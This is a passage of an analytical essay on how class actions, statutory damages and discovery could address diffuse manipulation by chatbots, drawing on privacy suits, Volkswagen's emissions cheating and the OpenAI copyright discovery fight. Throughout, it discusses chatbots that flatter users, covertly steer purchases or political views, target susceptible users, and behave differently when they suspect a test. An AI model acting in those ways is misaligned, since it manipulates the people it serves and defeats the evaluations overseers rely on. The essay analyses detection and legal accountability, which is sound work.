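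The injury requirement makes the higher totals much less likely. A missing warning about minors seems unlikely to injure most adults. The users who could claim an injury would have been affected in different ways, so a judge might refuse to certify them as a class.

According to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026), Oregon also allows $1,000 per violation without defining "violation", and requires plaintiffs to show an ascertainable loss or another injury in fact. Washington's law addresses manipulation more directly. The National Law Review reports that it requires companies to avoid "manipulative engagement techniques" with minors, such as excessive praise, and that people can sue under the state's consumer protection law. But the law sets no statutory damages, so someone harmed by a few flattering messages would have to prove how much money the harm was worth.

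In September 2026, California passed a second companion chatbot law, known as Adam's Law. From July 2027, the law (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119*, 2026) requires companies that let children use their chatbots to take reasonable measures against manipulative behaviours such as disproportionate flattery, discouraging a child from taking breaks, and presenting purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going.

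However, a child can sue only for actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000 per child, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress. The law also bars private plaintiffs from basing a claim under the state's unfair competition law on a violation. According to CalMatters (2026), earlier drafts would have let families seek punitive damages, but the final version doesn't mention them. Children who had each been flattered a little would have no private claim under this law, even if a million of them sued together.

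When those children can't act, public prosecutors can still seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one, without proving what any child lost. A negligent violation affecting a million children could cost up to $5 billion. California has banned one form of diffuse manipulation, but only for children, and has left most of the enforcement to the government.

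A statute written for the kettle problem could set a much smaller sum than $1,000 per user. If the company had a one-in-ten chance of losing a suit, a sum above $20 for each of the 100 million users would, on average, outweigh its $200 million gain. At $1,000 per user, the company would owe $100 billion if it lost, so a chance of losing just over 0.2% would make the scheme unprofitable. A sum that large might be useful against manipulation that people rarely discover, but it could also bankrupt a company over a minor lapse or persuade it to remove a feature that most users liked. A lower sum and an exact definition of a violation would be safer.

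### When no individual has a claim

Proportional and statutory damages both assume that the company wronged at least some individuals. Wilf-Townsend also describes aggregate wrongs, which exist only at the level of the group. In his example, a developer unlawfully trains a model on unsuccessful books, each by a different author. The authors want a share of the developer's profits. Removing any one book would have made no difference to the model, so no author can claim to have contributed to the profits. But without any of the books, the model would have been too poor to sell.

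Political influence by a chatbot could have the same structure. In the basic-income experiment, eight weeks of covert argument may have moved support by about 1 percentage point. A voter who heard a few one-sided remarks has hardly suffered a legal injury, but the same shift across a country could decide a close election. *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (Lu, 2025) describes how small influences can also add up when an algorithm manipulates the same person repeatedly. One instance may be harmless, but a hundred may shape that person's decisions. Unlike the voter, that person might eventually have a claim of their own.

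A class action doesn't normally create a claim that none of its members has. Wilf-Townsend thinks courts might make an exception for unjust enrichment, a flexible doctrine that lets them take away profits a defendant shouldn't keep. This could work for the authors, but it fits the election example poorly, because the company may have made no money from changing people's minds, and the people harmed would include voters who had never used the chatbot. A legislature could instead let a private person sue on the public's behalf, as in a US qui tam suit, where someone sues for the government and keeps part of what they recover without having to show that they were personally harmed.

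## What privacy and consumer class actions have won

Of the kinds of lawsuits that have reached a verdict, privacy suits most resemble the kettle case. In both, a technology company does something slight and hidden to millions of people, few of them notice, and hardly anyone loses enough to sue alone. American courts have handled privacy suits for more than a decade, long enough to see what users received and what the companies changed.

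### A switch that didn't stop the collection

Google accounts have a setting that supposedly controls whether Google saves a person's activity in apps, including apps made by other companies. When people turned it off, Google still collected anonymized data about their use of those apps, which helped it show advertisers that their ads were working.

Anibal Rodriguez and other users sued Google in 2020. In September 2025 a jury found that Google had invaded their privacy and awarded $425,651,947. The case covered July 2016 to September 2024, according to Fortune (2025). The Star's *Google defeats bid for billions of dollars of new penalties* (2026) puts the class at 98 million users, which makes the award $4.34 per user. The users' lawyers had asked for about $31 billion, or $318 per user.

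In *Rodriguez v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Richard Seeborg of the Northern District of California rejected Google's argument that the users didn't belong in one class because they objected to the collection of different data. Rodriguez, for example, objected to Google learning about the apps he used for sleep apnea and his home cameras, but was not much bothered about it learning about a shopping app. The users' main complaint was that Google had collected data after saying it wouldn't, which was the same whichever apps they had.

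The users also wanted $2.36 billion that they said Google had earned from the data. Seeborg refused, partly because the users' expert had no proper baseline. Suppose an advertiser spends $100 on ads, and $55 of that leads to downloads. The expert's method would credit the $55 to Google's tracking, even though the advertiser spent the money before Google tracked anything. The expert should have estimated how much less advertisers would have spent without the data. A Google witness testified that about 80% of advertisers used another company's tracking service anyway. The kettle buyers would have a similar problem if they sought the company's profits, since the company would have earned some commissions without any lean.

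Seeborg also refused to order Google to stop collecting the data or to destroy the models it had built with that data. After the trial, Google had added a warning that it can collect data not associated with a person's account "regardless of these settings". He reasoned that collecting the data wasn't illegal in itself, and that the warning had corrected the misleading statement.

A shopping chatbot company that lost in the same way might only have to add a line saying that commissions can affect its recommendations, which may not protect buyers much. In the book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels made no statistically significant difference to how many people chose sponsored books.

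The users' lawyers were awarded $146.8 million, about a third of the award, according to Law360's *'Exemplary Performance' Earns Google Users' Attys $146.8M*. That leaves about $2.85 per user before administrative costs. Seeborg has since refused another request to throw out the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Refuses To Toss $425M Privacy Verdict Against Google* (2026). Google filed a notice of appeal on September 21, 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals $425M Privacy Verdict* (2026), so payment is still uncertain six years after the suit began.

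### Five dollars or five thousand

The period-tracking app Flo required new users to say when their last period had started and whether they wanted to get pregnant. Flo promised to keep their health information confidential, but the app contained software kits from Meta and Google that passed information about periods and pregnancies to both companies.

The sharing ended before the class action began. The defendants later argued that the time limit for suing them began to run when the Wall Street Journal published an article on February 22, 2019. Flo stopped sharing the data in early 2019 and settled with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, in 2021, according to MediaPost's *Meta Violated California Wiretap Law, Jury Finds*. The settlement required Flo to get users' permission before sharing their health information again.

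The class action began in 2021 and went to trial in July 2025. Google and the analytics company Flurry settled before the trial, and Flo settled during it. Meta was the only defendant left, and the jury took about three hours to find that it had violated a California law against eavesdropping and recording.

In *Frasco v. Flo Health, Inc* (2025), Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California let the users sue together because they had all seen the same privacy promises, used the same app and sent data through the same software. Meta pointed to news articles as evidence that some users knew about the sharing, but it did not try to show that many of them had read the articles. Donato thought a jury could decide consent for everyone "in one fell swoop".

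The settlements total $59.5 million. HIPAA Journal reports $48 million from Google, $8 million from Flo and $3.5 million from Flurry, and says Flo will display a privacy notice on its website for a year. The class has roughly 12 million members, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo App’s $56 Million Privacy Settlement Gets Early Nod* (2026), so the money comes to about $5 each before fees.

Meta may owe each person a thousand times as much. The users' lawyers say California law fixes damages at $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). Only Californians can claim against Meta, but 1.6 million of them could have claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Flo Privacy Suit May Cost Meta Billions as Judge Backs Users* (2025). At $5,000 each, Meta would owe $8 billion if all of them qualified. In March 2026,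 seven months after the verdict, Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo Privacy Plaintiffs Want Meta’s Help Contacting Class* (2026) still said Meta "could face" billions in damages.

Google had faced the same claim from the same Californians. If they had won $5,000 each, it too could have owed $8 billion, but it settled two weeks before trial for $48 million, or 0.6% of that. Perhaps neither side expected the users to win, or neither believed that a court would ever award the full amount.

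### When charities get the money

Some settlements pay class members nothing. In 2024, Google settled a suit alleging that it had misled people about the privacy of Incognito, Chrome's private browsing mode. According to Bloomberg Law's *Google’s Trial Loss Shows Distaste of Complicated Privacy Terms*, Google deleted data and changed internal policies, but the class received no money.

Other settlements create a fund and give it to charities. Lawyers call this cy pres, from a Norman French phrase meaning "as near as possible". A judge who can't get the money to the people who were wronged looks for the next best use, such as funding a group that works on the same problem.

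The biggest current dispute over this practice also involves Google. An Associated Press investigation found that the company kept storing the locations of people who had turned off a setting called Location History, according to Courthouse News. Users sued in 2018, and Google agreed to correct the practice and pay $62 million without admitting wrongdoing.

The class included an estimated 247.7 million people, about three-quarters of the US population, so the fund amounted to 25 cents per person. The trial judge gave $18.6 million to the lawyers and $42.64 million to 21 organizations for work on privacy. The three named plaintiffs got $5,000 each, and no other class members were paid.

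In August 2026, a federal appeals court approved this by two votes to one in *In re Google Location History Litigation* (Clifton and Forrest, 2026). Judges Clifton and Forrest disagreed about whether the lower-court judge should have tried to pay users first. Clifton, writing for the majority, thought that privacy groups could help the whole class, whereas a claims process would pay "tiny amounts of money to a tiny fraction of the class". He also saw no reliable way to check whether claimants had really turned the setting off.

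Judge Forrest replied that no court would tell a person who had won damages in an individual suit that giving the money to charity was just as good. She thought users might remember their settings or be able to look them up, and that a sworn statement might be enough proof.

The trial judge had relied on estimates of what it would cost to process claims. Combining them with the $42.64 million that went to charities shows roughly what claimants could have received:

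| Share of the class that claims | Number of claimants | Processing cost | Payment to each claimant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 million | $1.9 million | $16.45 |
| 3% | 7.4 million | $4.0 million | $5.20 |
| 7% | 17.3 million | $8.2 million | $1.99 |

Forrest has the better argument on cost, since processing claims would have used between 4% and 19% of the money and left more than $34 million for users. But at least 93% of the class would still have received nothing, and Clifton's worry about false claims is harder to answer.

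Courts haven't settled how small payments to class members must be before a settlement can leave them out. The same appeals court had earlier approved giving charities a $6.5 million Facebook fund that would have paid its 3.6 million class members $1.81 each. It also approved giving away $13 million from Google, whose Street View cars had collected data from home Wi-Fi networks. That money went to nine privacy groups, according to Justia's *Joffe v. Google, Inc* (2021). Forrest pointed out that other large settlements have paid class members directly even though the fund came to less than $1.50 per person.

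The choice of charity can also be contentious. Forrest described a case in which settlement money for buyers of price-fixed NASCAR souvenirs went to the Make-a-Wish Foundation. In the Facebook case, the money set up a new charity that a Facebook executive would help run. Objectors to the location settlement complained that some of the 21 organizations did ideological work many users would oppose. Clifton answered that some disagreement is unremarkable in a class of 247.7 million people.

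Twenty state attorneys general supported the objectors. The objectors' lawyer, Theodore Frank, plans to ask the US Supreme Court to hear the case, according to the Daily Journal's *Google privacy settlement objector plans Supreme Court appeal* (2026).

In the kettle case, most of the money might go to charity even if the court tried to pay users first. Each user's average loss is $2. If 3% of the 100 million users claimed that sum, they would receive $6 million of a $200 million fund, leaving $194 million. Forrest accepts that when each person's loss is a definite amount, a court can decline to pay claimants more than they lost. The rest could go to charity, to the government or, in exceptional cases, back to the company. If the company got it back, it would pay only $6 million plus fees and costs after gaining $200 million, so a low claims rate would remove most of the deterrent.

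### Why so few people claim

The objectors in the location case expected 1.5% of the class to file claims, which would have meant almost $17 per claimant before fees and costs. That rate and those in the table are untested forecasts, because there was no claims process. But both sides assumed that the vast majority of people would not file claims.

To make a claim, people have to hear about the settlement, realize that it applies to them and decide that a few dollars are worth filling out a form. In the Flo case, the parties told class members about the suit through social media and print ads, app notifications and emails. The later settlements required another round of notices, and the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the court to make Meta help them find class members.

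When manipulation is hidden, it is particularly hard for people to realize that a settlement applies to them. A Flo user knows whether she entered her period dates, but a kettle buyer doesn't know whether the chatbot's bias changed its recommendation, and so couldn't honestly answer a form that asked "Were you affected?" A workable form would have to ask something simpler, such as whether the person had bought a kettle on the chatbot's advice.

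Easier forms also attract false claims. Maatman and Riley warn in *DMCAR Trend #9* that people are using AI to generate thousands of claims, which dilute payments to real class members, though the review comes from a law firm that defends companies. Such claims weaken Forrest's suggestion that a sworn statement might be enough.

A court could avoid the problem by ordering automatic payments, but Google said it couldn't reliably identify the people in the location class, since one person can have several accounts and several people can share one. A company that sells chatbot subscriptions could more easily credit the accounts it already charges. Paying people who use a chatbot for free would be harder, because they may have given the company only an email address.

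When people do have to file claims, those who file receive more if few others do. Oracle agreed to pay $115 million to settle a privacy suit over its online data collection, and an appeals court upheld a plan to divide the money equally among claimants (Bloomberg Law, *Oracle’s $115 Million Deal Affirmed After Ad Tech Arm Shuttered*, 2026). As the headline suggests, Oracle has also closed its advertising technology business, which is a much bigger change than a new disclosure, although it may have done so for reasons unrelated to the suit.

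### Who benefits

The most common complaint about class actions is that they benefit the lawyers more than anyone else. In the location case, the lawyers received $18.6 million while the people they represented received no money. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *In re Google Location History Litigation* argues that the lawyers "should receive nothing, just like the class". The institute is an advocate for the objectors, but judges who approve settlements have similar concerns. Donato said in October 2026 that he would approve the Flo settlements, but he cut the lawyers' $19 million request by 5% and accused them of "taking money out of consumers' pockets", according to Law360's *Judge 'Put Off' By Atty Fee Bid In $59.5M Menstrual App Deal*.

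A more serious concern is that lawyers might settle for too little in order to collect a fee without risking a trial. That concern led the appeals court to reject the first tax-loan settlement, and Google's two tracking cases give some reason to worry. In both, users said they had turned off a setting and Google had kept collecting data. The location case settled for 25 cents per person, while the jury in the other case awarded $4.34, about 17 times as much. A fair settlement would still have been smaller than the verdict, because the lawyers who went to trial could have lost and may still lose on appeal. But it probably wouldn't have been 17 times smaller unless the location case was much weaker.

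Critics also say that class actions let plaintiffs use weak claims to extract money from companies. In the Flo trial, one claim accused Flo of violating a medical privacy law. Donato told the plaintiffs they seemed to have "an insurmountable problem", because the evidence did not fit the law's definitions of a patient or a healthcare provider. He invited them to file a brief, but they and Flo announced a settlement instead. Flo still faced other claims, so it didn't necessarily pay the $8 million to get rid of a weak one.

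Courts dismiss some weak cases early. In September 2026, a judge threw out a proposed class action accusing Meta of secretly capturing users' "voiceprints". The man who sued had agreed, when he opened his account, to let Meta use his data, according to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*.

Defenders can point out that almost nobody would have sued Google for $4.34. The class action forced the company to defend itself before a jury and correct what it told users. The lawyers worked for years without knowing whether they would be paid, and the judge who awarded them $146.8 million called the fee "extraordinary" but justified by their performance.

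Part of this disagreement is about whether class actions are meant to compensate users or deter companies. Money that goes to lawyers or charities doesn't compensate users, but for deterrence it hardly matters who receives it, because Google loses $62 million either way. Deterrence is the more sensible measure for diffuse manipulation, since a $2 payment makes little difference to any user. By that measure, a suit should make the company give up more than it gained and stop what it was doing.

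By that measure, the results so far are unimpressive or hard to judge. If the plaintiffs in Rodriguez were right about Google's profits, the verdict amounted to only 18% of them. Seeborg thought the jury had probably put the profits below $425 million, in which case the verdict covered all of them. Google can also keep collecting the data as long as it warns people.

The suits are also slow. The location case is eight years old and may not be over. A chatbot company could replace its model many times in eight years, so an order to correct a particular model's lean might come long after the company had stopped using that model.

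### What the successful suits had in common

The table gives sums before lawyers' fees.

| Suit | Sum | Per class member | Change in conduct | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, app activity | $425.7 million | $4.34 | A clearer warning; collection can continue | On appeal |
| Flo, settling companies | $59.5 million | About $5 | A website notice; the sharing had ended in 2019 | Judge said in October 2026 that he would approve |
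| Flo, verdict against Meta | Possibly $8 billion | Possibly $5,000 | The sharing had ended in 2019 | Liability found in August 2025; billions still possible in March 2026 |
| Google, location history | $62 million | $0.25, none of it paid to ordinary members | Google agreed to correct the practice | Upheld; Supreme Court request planned |
| Google, Incognito | None | None | Data deleted, internal policies changed | Settled in 2024 |

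These five outcomes are weak evidence that class actions succeed when a company has treated everyone alike, kept records of what it did and faces a fixed sum per violation. Three of them involve one company's tracking, and lawyers tend to bring the cases they expect to win. Other suits give some idea of how much each factor matters.

Uniform conduct seems to matter most, and it persuaded both Seeborg and Donato to keep the users in one class. In November 2026, another judge certified four classes of Facebook users who say Meta collected their health information through tracking tools on healthcare providers' websites. Law360's *Meta Users Win Class Cert. In Pixel Healthcare Data Suit* reports that the judge rejected Meta's argument that individual questions would dominate.

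A court may refuse to certify a class even when a practice affects many people in a similar way. People who had not linked Chrome to their Google accounts accused Google of collecting their data anyway. An appeals court revived their suit, reasoning that an average user probably didn't understand what data they were giving up, but the trial judge refused to certify a class in 2025. The plaintiffs continued with their individual claims, most of which survived Google's motion to dismiss, according to Law360's *Google Can't Ditch Most Chrome Privacy Claims*. So a refusal to certify doesn't always end a case, but here it removed the risk that Google would have to pay everyone else in the proposed class.

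Good records have more effect on who gets paid than on whether the company pays. Flo had data that could help verify the size of the class and identify fake entries. Google said its records couldn't identify the members of the class in the location-tracking case. It still paid $62 million, but none of that went to ordinary class members. A chatbot company that stores conversations under account names would have trouble arguing that its records can't identify class members.

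Class actions can succeed without a law that sets damages per violation, as the Rodriguez verdict shows, but such a law can greatly increase what a company has to pay. The clearest example is a copyright case in which three authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate sites. The law allowed damages of up to $150,000 per work if the infringement was willful. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion soon after a judge certified a class in July 2025. Maatman and Riley call it the largest class action settlement of that year.

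In June 2025, a different judge in the same court had ruled for Meta in a similar dispute. Thirteen authors had sued the company for training its models on books from pirate libraries. The judge thought this use was transformative enough that the authors had to show it had harmed the market for their books, and they had no meaningful evidence of harm. The potential damages for each book were just as high, but the authors couldn't collect them without first proving that Meta had broken the law.

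Another feature of the privacy cases in the table may be just as important. In all but the Street View case, plaintiffs alleged that the company had misled users about what it collected or shared, which gave the court a specific statement to compare with what the company did. The voiceprint case failed because Meta had asked for permission. In the Street View case, the people whose Wi-Fi data Google collected from the street had no privacy setting to rely on.

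This would help the kettle buyers if the company had advertised impartial advice. A hidden instruction to favor high-commission kettles would be the same for every buyer, and the company's logs would show the resulting recommendations. The buyers could not claim a fixed sum unless a legislature provided one, so they would probably end up closer to Google's $4.34 than to Meta's $5,000.

Flattery does not fit the pattern well. It varies between conversations, and a company that promised only a "helpful" assistant has said nothing clearly false. Plaintiffs would have to rely on how the company trained the model.

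Plaintiffs would also have to describe that conduct before seeing the company's records. It doesn't help that the company treated all users alike if none of them knows what it did. In July 2026, a judge dismissed a proposed class action accusing Google of using its AI assistant Gemini to track private emails, chats and video calls. According to Law360's *Google Slips Suit Over Alleged AI Spying On Users, For Now*, the plaintiffs hadn't been specific enough about what data Google had accessed, but the judge let them try again.

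Investors sometimes have an easier case than users over the same behaviour, because a fall in the share price gives them a measurable loss. Maatman and Riley describe a suit in which investors in AppLovin, an advertising company, allege that it attributed its success to advanced AI when much of its revenue came from manipulative practices, such as installing apps on people's phones without asking. The share price fell by more than 12% after critics published reports of these practices. The harm an unwanted app did to each phone owner would be much harder to measure.

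Apple's investors have brought a similar suit over its assistant Siri. They allege that Apple kept saying new AI features would arrive in early 2025, until it admitted in March of that year that they would take longer. Its share price fell by almost $47 after the announcements. If news of a biased chatbot caused a similar fall, investors might be able to sue even if no user could prove a loss. But they would have to show that the company had made a false statement to investors, and any money would go to them instead of the users.

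A state can seek money without certifying a class. In October 2026, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading the public about privacy, including after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial* quotes a description of the company's lies as "systematically broadcast". According to Global News' *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers* (2026), the state's attorney general called it one of the largest single-state verdicts against the company, if not the largest. The award to New Mexico, which has about 2 million people, is nearly 59 times what the jury gave 98 million Google users.

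## What lawsuits bring to light, and what they would show about a model

Some of the privacy suits, such as those over Google's location tracking and the Flo app, began only after journalists had exposed the practice. The lawyers in those cases had to prove something that was already public.

A suit over a biased chatbot would probably need a similar start, because the company doesn't have to open its files until the complaint survives a motion to dismiss. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), federal courts have required a complaint to contain enough facts to make the wrong plausible. In that case, phone companies had stayed out of one another's territories, and the Supreme Court dismissed the suit because they could have done so out of ordinary caution as easily as through a conspiracy. Similarly, a chatbot that often recommends expensive kettles may have hidden instructions to do so,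 or it may have learned to from many good reviews.

### Who finds out first

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) traced how 216 alleged frauds at large US companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who set off the exposure. Where neither management nor the board had revealed the fraud, employees did so most often (17% of cases). Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, accounted for 14.5%, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, and plaintiffs' lawyers for only 3%.

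Part of the reason is that employees learn about misconduct in the course of their normal work, while an outside lawyer would have great difficulty finding it. Money also matters. In healthcare, where employees who report fraud against the government can often claim a share of the money recovered, they revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

Private lawyers seem better at uncovering wrongdoing in antitrust. The American Antitrust Institute (2018) reviewed 60 private cases and found that 25 (42%) did not follow government action. Those 25 recovered between $5.1 billion and $6.4 billion. But a case can begin without the government and still depend on a journalist or a suspicious customer, so 42% is not the share that lawyers discovered.

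Neither figure transfers directly to chatbots. Price-fixing victims are often businesses that watch what they pay, and Dyck and colleagues drew their sample from shareholder class actions, which law firms file almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price. No such drop occurs when a chatbot starts to favor certain kettles. Both samples also leave out wrongs that nobody discovered, and most hidden manipulation could go undiscovered.

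If the company had told its chatbot to favor high-commission kettles, the employees who wrote the instruction would know, but there might be no employee who knew if the bias came from training. Someone might have noticed that commissions had risen after an update and considered the update a success.

### Volkswagen's two sets of results

Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known case of a product that behaved differently under test, and lawyers did not discover that either. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted on American roads. The engineers drove three cars fitted with portable measuring equipment. Two of them, a Volkswagen Jetta and a Volkswagen Passat, had passed in the laboratory, but in the road results published in 2014, the Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit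 of nitrogen oxides and the Passat 5 to 20 times.

The engineers did not know why the cars polluted more on the road than in the laboratory. California and federal regulators questioned Volkswagen for more than a year, and the company blamed technical problems and offered a recall. In September 2015, when the regulators were threatening not to approve its next models, Volkswagen admitted that its software was designed to cheat. The software recognized laboratory tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls up only during those tests. Volkswagen later admitted that it had used the recall to make the software better at recognizing tests.

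Owners began to sue within days of the announcement, so their lawsuits added little to what people knew about the software. But the lawsuits helped owners win a settlement in June 2016, about nine months after Volkswagen's admission. The settlement, with owners and the government, was worth up to $14.7 billion and included buying back cars.

An auditor could copy the engineers' method by asking a chatbot the same questions in an obvious test and from ordinary accounts. This comparison would miss any manipulation that was the same in both settings. The engineers could also compare their readings with a legal limit, but no such limit exists for how often a chatbot may recommend expensive kettles. An auditor would therefore need an honest chatbot as a baseline, which would be hard to establish.

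### What company files added

Lawsuits have been more useful for finding out what companies knew. Doctors had linked smoking to lung cancer by 1950 without the help of lawsuits, but outsiders lacked proof of what the cigarette makers believed in private. Some of it leaked in 1994, when an anonymous sender mailed about 4,000 pages from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to a professor in San Francisco. In a 1963 memo, the company's top lawyer had written that nicotine was addictive, but the heads of the major tobacco companies told Congress in 1994 that they believed it was not.

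Minnesota and a health insurer sued the industry that year and obtained roughly 35 million pages of documents. The 1998 settlement kept the collection open to the public, and a settlement with 46 other states required the companies to put their documents online. An archive at the University of California, San Francisco, now holds more than 14 million documents, including the companies' own research on how people smoke "light" cigarettes. A federal judge relied heavily on such files in finding that the companies had deliberately misled smokers about those cigarettes.

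A public archive on that scale is unusual. It came from suits by states, which wanted to change the industry as well as recover money. Class members who have each lost $2 have less reason to hold out for publication, and their lawyers earn nothing extra by insisting on it.

Documents from the suits over social media resemble the tobacco files. In 2020, Meta and the survey company Nielsen studied what happened when people stopped using Facebook for a week. The participants reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and comparison with others, according to a court filing by school districts that became public in November 2025. Meta stopped the project. One employee worried that keeping quiet about the results would look like what the tobacco companies had done.

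Meta replied that the method was flawed. The objection had some merit, since people who know they are giving something up may expect to feel better and report that they do. But economists outside the company had already published a randomized experiment in which leaving Facebook for four weeks slightly improved people's well-being. Meta's own study was useful to the plaintiffs mainly as evidence that the company had seen a warning and decided not to look further.

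In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman known as K.G.M., who said the design of their platforms had made her use social media compulsively as a child. Hers was the first of many coordinated cases to go to trial. Her lawyer showed the jury a conversation in which a Meta employee compared Instagram to a drug and its staff to "pushers", and Google documents that compared some of the company's products to a casino. The lawyer also cited a Meta survey of teenagers and parents, saying it had found that parental controls made little difference.

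Half of the $6 million was punitive damages. California law allows these only for malice, oppression or fraud, so the plaintiff had to show what people inside the companies knew. The documents were less helpful in showing whether social media had caused her problems. Meta blamed her difficult family life, and the jury had to weigh evidence about her in particular. A class of 100 million users whom a chatbot had mildly flattered could use the same sort of documents, but it couldn't present individual evidence about every user.

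### Twenty million conversations

A copyright case is the best guide to what a court might order a chatbot company to produce. The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had trained its models on the paper's articles and that the models could reproduce passages. The Times found evidence itself by prompting the models, and it attached the matching text to its complaint. Anyone can recognize a copied paragraph by comparing it with the original, but a biased recommendation can't be recognized this way.

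The Times and other publishers then wanted to know how often ordinary users received such passages. They proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. OpenAI compresses old conversations, so anyone searching them has to decompress them first. Both sides agreed that a sample would allow statistical conclusions about the rest.

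The publishers and OpenAI disagreed about which of the 20 million conversations OpenAI had to hand over. OpenAI (2025) wanted to search for and produce only those related to the publishers' articles. The publishers had estimated that between 0.001% and 0.006% would qualify, which is 200 to 1,200 conversations. OpenAI objected that the other conversations had nothing to do with the case and belonged to people who had asked for help with love letters, immigration problems or their finances.

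In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. National Law Review's *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit* (2026) explains that even conversations without copied text could help show whether ChatGPT competes with the publishers' work. Stein considered the users' privacy interests "sincere" but adequately protected, because the sample was a small part of the tens of billions of conversations OpenAI had stored, the company would remove identifying details, and a court order restricted what the publishers could do with the remaining text. He also thought it mattered that users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily, unlike people whose phones have been tapped.

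The ruling on relevance would help the kettle buyers more than the number would. They would need ordinary shopping conversations to show how often the chatbot recommends each product, and a search for suspicious conversations would miss most of the evidence.

OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8. At that rate, 10 billion conversations would contain about 12,000 instances. OpenAI says the publishers' experts found similarly low rates.

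The same sample of 20 million conversations could answer some questions about manipulation. If one conversation in 1,000 is a request for shopping advice, the sample would contain 20,000 of them. That is more than the 14,700 needed to distinguish a 10% rate of recommending the more expensive product from an 11% rate, provided the experts could rerun the conversations on an honest chatbot. Distorted beliefs are a rarer and more serious problem, but if ChatGPT users adopted them at the 0.048% rate Sharma and colleagues found for Claude, the sample would include about 9,600 such conversations.

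But protecting users' privacy can remove the evidence of manipulation. The chatbot trained by Williams, Carroll and colleagues identified susceptible users from hints in what they had said about themselves, and a privacy tool might delete some of those hints. OpenAI's first version of the sample, in December 2025, had more than 19 billion redactions, or over a thousand per conversation. Wang called it "unusable", and OpenAI produced a version with fewer redactions in January. A random sample of conversations also rarely includes two from the same person, so it would be a poor way to study flattery that builds up over months.

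In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations from before it installed a filter against copied text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). Plaintiffs in a manipulation case would also want older conversations, because a company that had quietly fixed its chatbot could otherwise produce a sample from after the fix that showed no manipulation.

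The Times made its first requests in February 2024 and did not have a usable sample until 23 months later. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that, as of November 2026, Stein had still not decided whether training on the articles was legal.

### What a manipulation suit could ask for

Logs show what a chatbot told its users, but plaintiffs would need other records to find out where a tendency came from and who knew about it.

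| Record | What it could reveal about behavioural misalignment | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewards | Whether the company rewarded approval, long conversations or sales, and how heavily | Whether that reward caused the behaviour |
| A/B tests | Whether users came back more often, or spent more, with the more flattering or pushier version | Any fault the two versions shared |
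| Launch debates | Who objected to a release and why the company went ahead | Whether the objection was correct |
| Evaluations | What the company tested for, what it found and what it never tested | How the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test |
| Logs | How often the chatbot flattered or steered real users | What users would have done otherwise, and what they did next |
| The model and its earlier versions | Whether the behaviour disappears without a particular instruction or reward | How much money anyone lost |

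The A/B tests could be the most damaging evidence. A company usually runs them to decide what to release, so it has a record of the options and the measurements it used to choose between them. Suppose one version of the shopping chatbot earned 8% more in commissions but caused 3% more returns, and the company released it to everyone. Plaintiffs could argue that the company had seen the harm and accepted it. If the company had never counted returns, the record would show only that commissions rose.

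Debates before a launch matter most when the metrics looked good. OpenAI disclosed that some testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update. In a lawsuit, plaintiffs could request the testers' messages and find out how strongly they objected and who read those messages.

Plaintiffs also need to know what to ask for. In June 2024, OpenAI sent the publishers a list of search terms that included "Giraffe", which turned out to be the name of an internal project connected with searches for the publishers' content. In their motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) say they got clear testimony about the project only in April 2026, six weeks after the deadline for collecting facts. A plaintiff looking for tests of sycophancy may not know what the company called them.

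### Knowing about a tendency and explaining it

Discovery mostly produces evidence about people. It can show that a manager read a report or ignored a warning. In one unsealed message from the copyright case, the head of ChatGPT wrote that AI products were "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, according to *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The message is good evidence of what a senior person at OpenAI believed, but it doesn't measure how many readers the publishers lost.

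The same gap would exist in a case about flattery. A message that read "users love the new version, even though it agrees with everything" would prove that someone at the company knew, and a jury might award punitive damages because of it. But it wouldn't explain why the chatbot agreed with everything. The cause could have been users' ratings, the preferences of paid raters, the memory feature or some combination.

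To find the cause, the company, or an expert with access to its systems, would have to train versions of the model that each leave something out and see which of them still flatter. Removing one change at a time may not be enough if the changes cause flattery only in combination, as OpenAI suspected of its April 2025 update. Testing every combination of three changes requires eight versions, and ten changes require 1,024. Experts could use smaller models to save money, but the company would object that small models may behave differently.

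Volkswagen's engineers wrote instructions that other engineers could read. In 2017, Moritz Contag and colleagues extracted the software from hundreds of versions of the cars' control units and found the code that detected when a car was being tested. A tendency that a model learns in training is instead spread over billions of numbers that nobody wrote, and the tools for interpreting them are still crude.

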